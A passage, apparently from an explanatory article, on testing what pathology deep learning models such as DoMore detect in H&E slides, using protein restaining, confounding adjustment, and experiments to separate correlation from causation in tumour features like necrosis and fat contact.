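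The comparison of real protein measurements with outcomes supports a link between these protein pairs and outcome. It doesn't show that the highlighted tiles contain the proteins, because the measurements weren't compared with the map. The Stanford samples have both an H&E image and real protein measurements, so the researchers could also compute attributions for those samples and compare the real protein levels in the tiles with the highest and lowest attributions.

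Oslo University Hospital's project *Learning from Deep Learning* (not the Google blog post of the same name) uses a more direct design to study the DoMore model for colorectal cancer. Researchers remove the stain from H&E sections, restain them to show where particular proteins are, and compare the proteins with the areas the model rates as high-risk or low-risk. Because the proteins are measured with antibodies on the same tissue, the results can contradict the model, which virtual proteins can't easily do. The project page, updated in April 2026, describes aims and methods but no results.

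Restaining the highlighted tissue would show whether the inflammation in low-risk tiles consists of lymphocytes or neutrophils, a point on which the colorectal studies disagree, and whether a pale, fibrous area contains active connective tissue cells that pathologists associate with spread. It could also rule out some explanations based on staining or blur. But if tiles with the same protein profile got very different scores depending on how the original slide looked, the model would be responding to the slide's preparation.

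Measuring a protein such as Ki-67 in the tissue can't show that the model relied on it, since the model sees only the H&E image. It also doesn't remove confounding. If large tumours have more necrosis and more Ki-67, measuring both will confirm only that they occur together. To find out whether either one predicts survival by itself, researchers have to compare patients whose tumours have the same size and stage, preferably at hospitals that didn't contribute to the training data.

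### What only an experiment can show

A feature that predicts survival in every hospital, even after adjustment for every measured variable, may not affect survival. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a genetic condition that affects behaviour. A model can detect the condition from the behaviour, but treating the behaviour won't change the genes. Necrosis could similarly be a sign that a tumour is growing fast rather than a cause of its spread.

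Editing a slide doesn't answer the question either. When Kaczmarzyk and colleagues copied lymphocytes into high-risk slides, they tested only the model. Finding out whether more lymphocytes would help those patients would take a treatment trial.

To test whether contact with fat makes tumours more invasive, researchers could grow cancer cells with and without fat cells. They could then block FABP4 and CD36, fat-handling genes that are more active in these tumours, and see whether the difference disappears. Animal studies could test whether blocking these genes reduces spread. If it did, the next step would be a trial in patients whose tumours touch fat. If blocking the genes made no difference, contact with fat could still help doctors choose patients for closer follow-up, because it would only need to predict outcomes reliably, not cause them.
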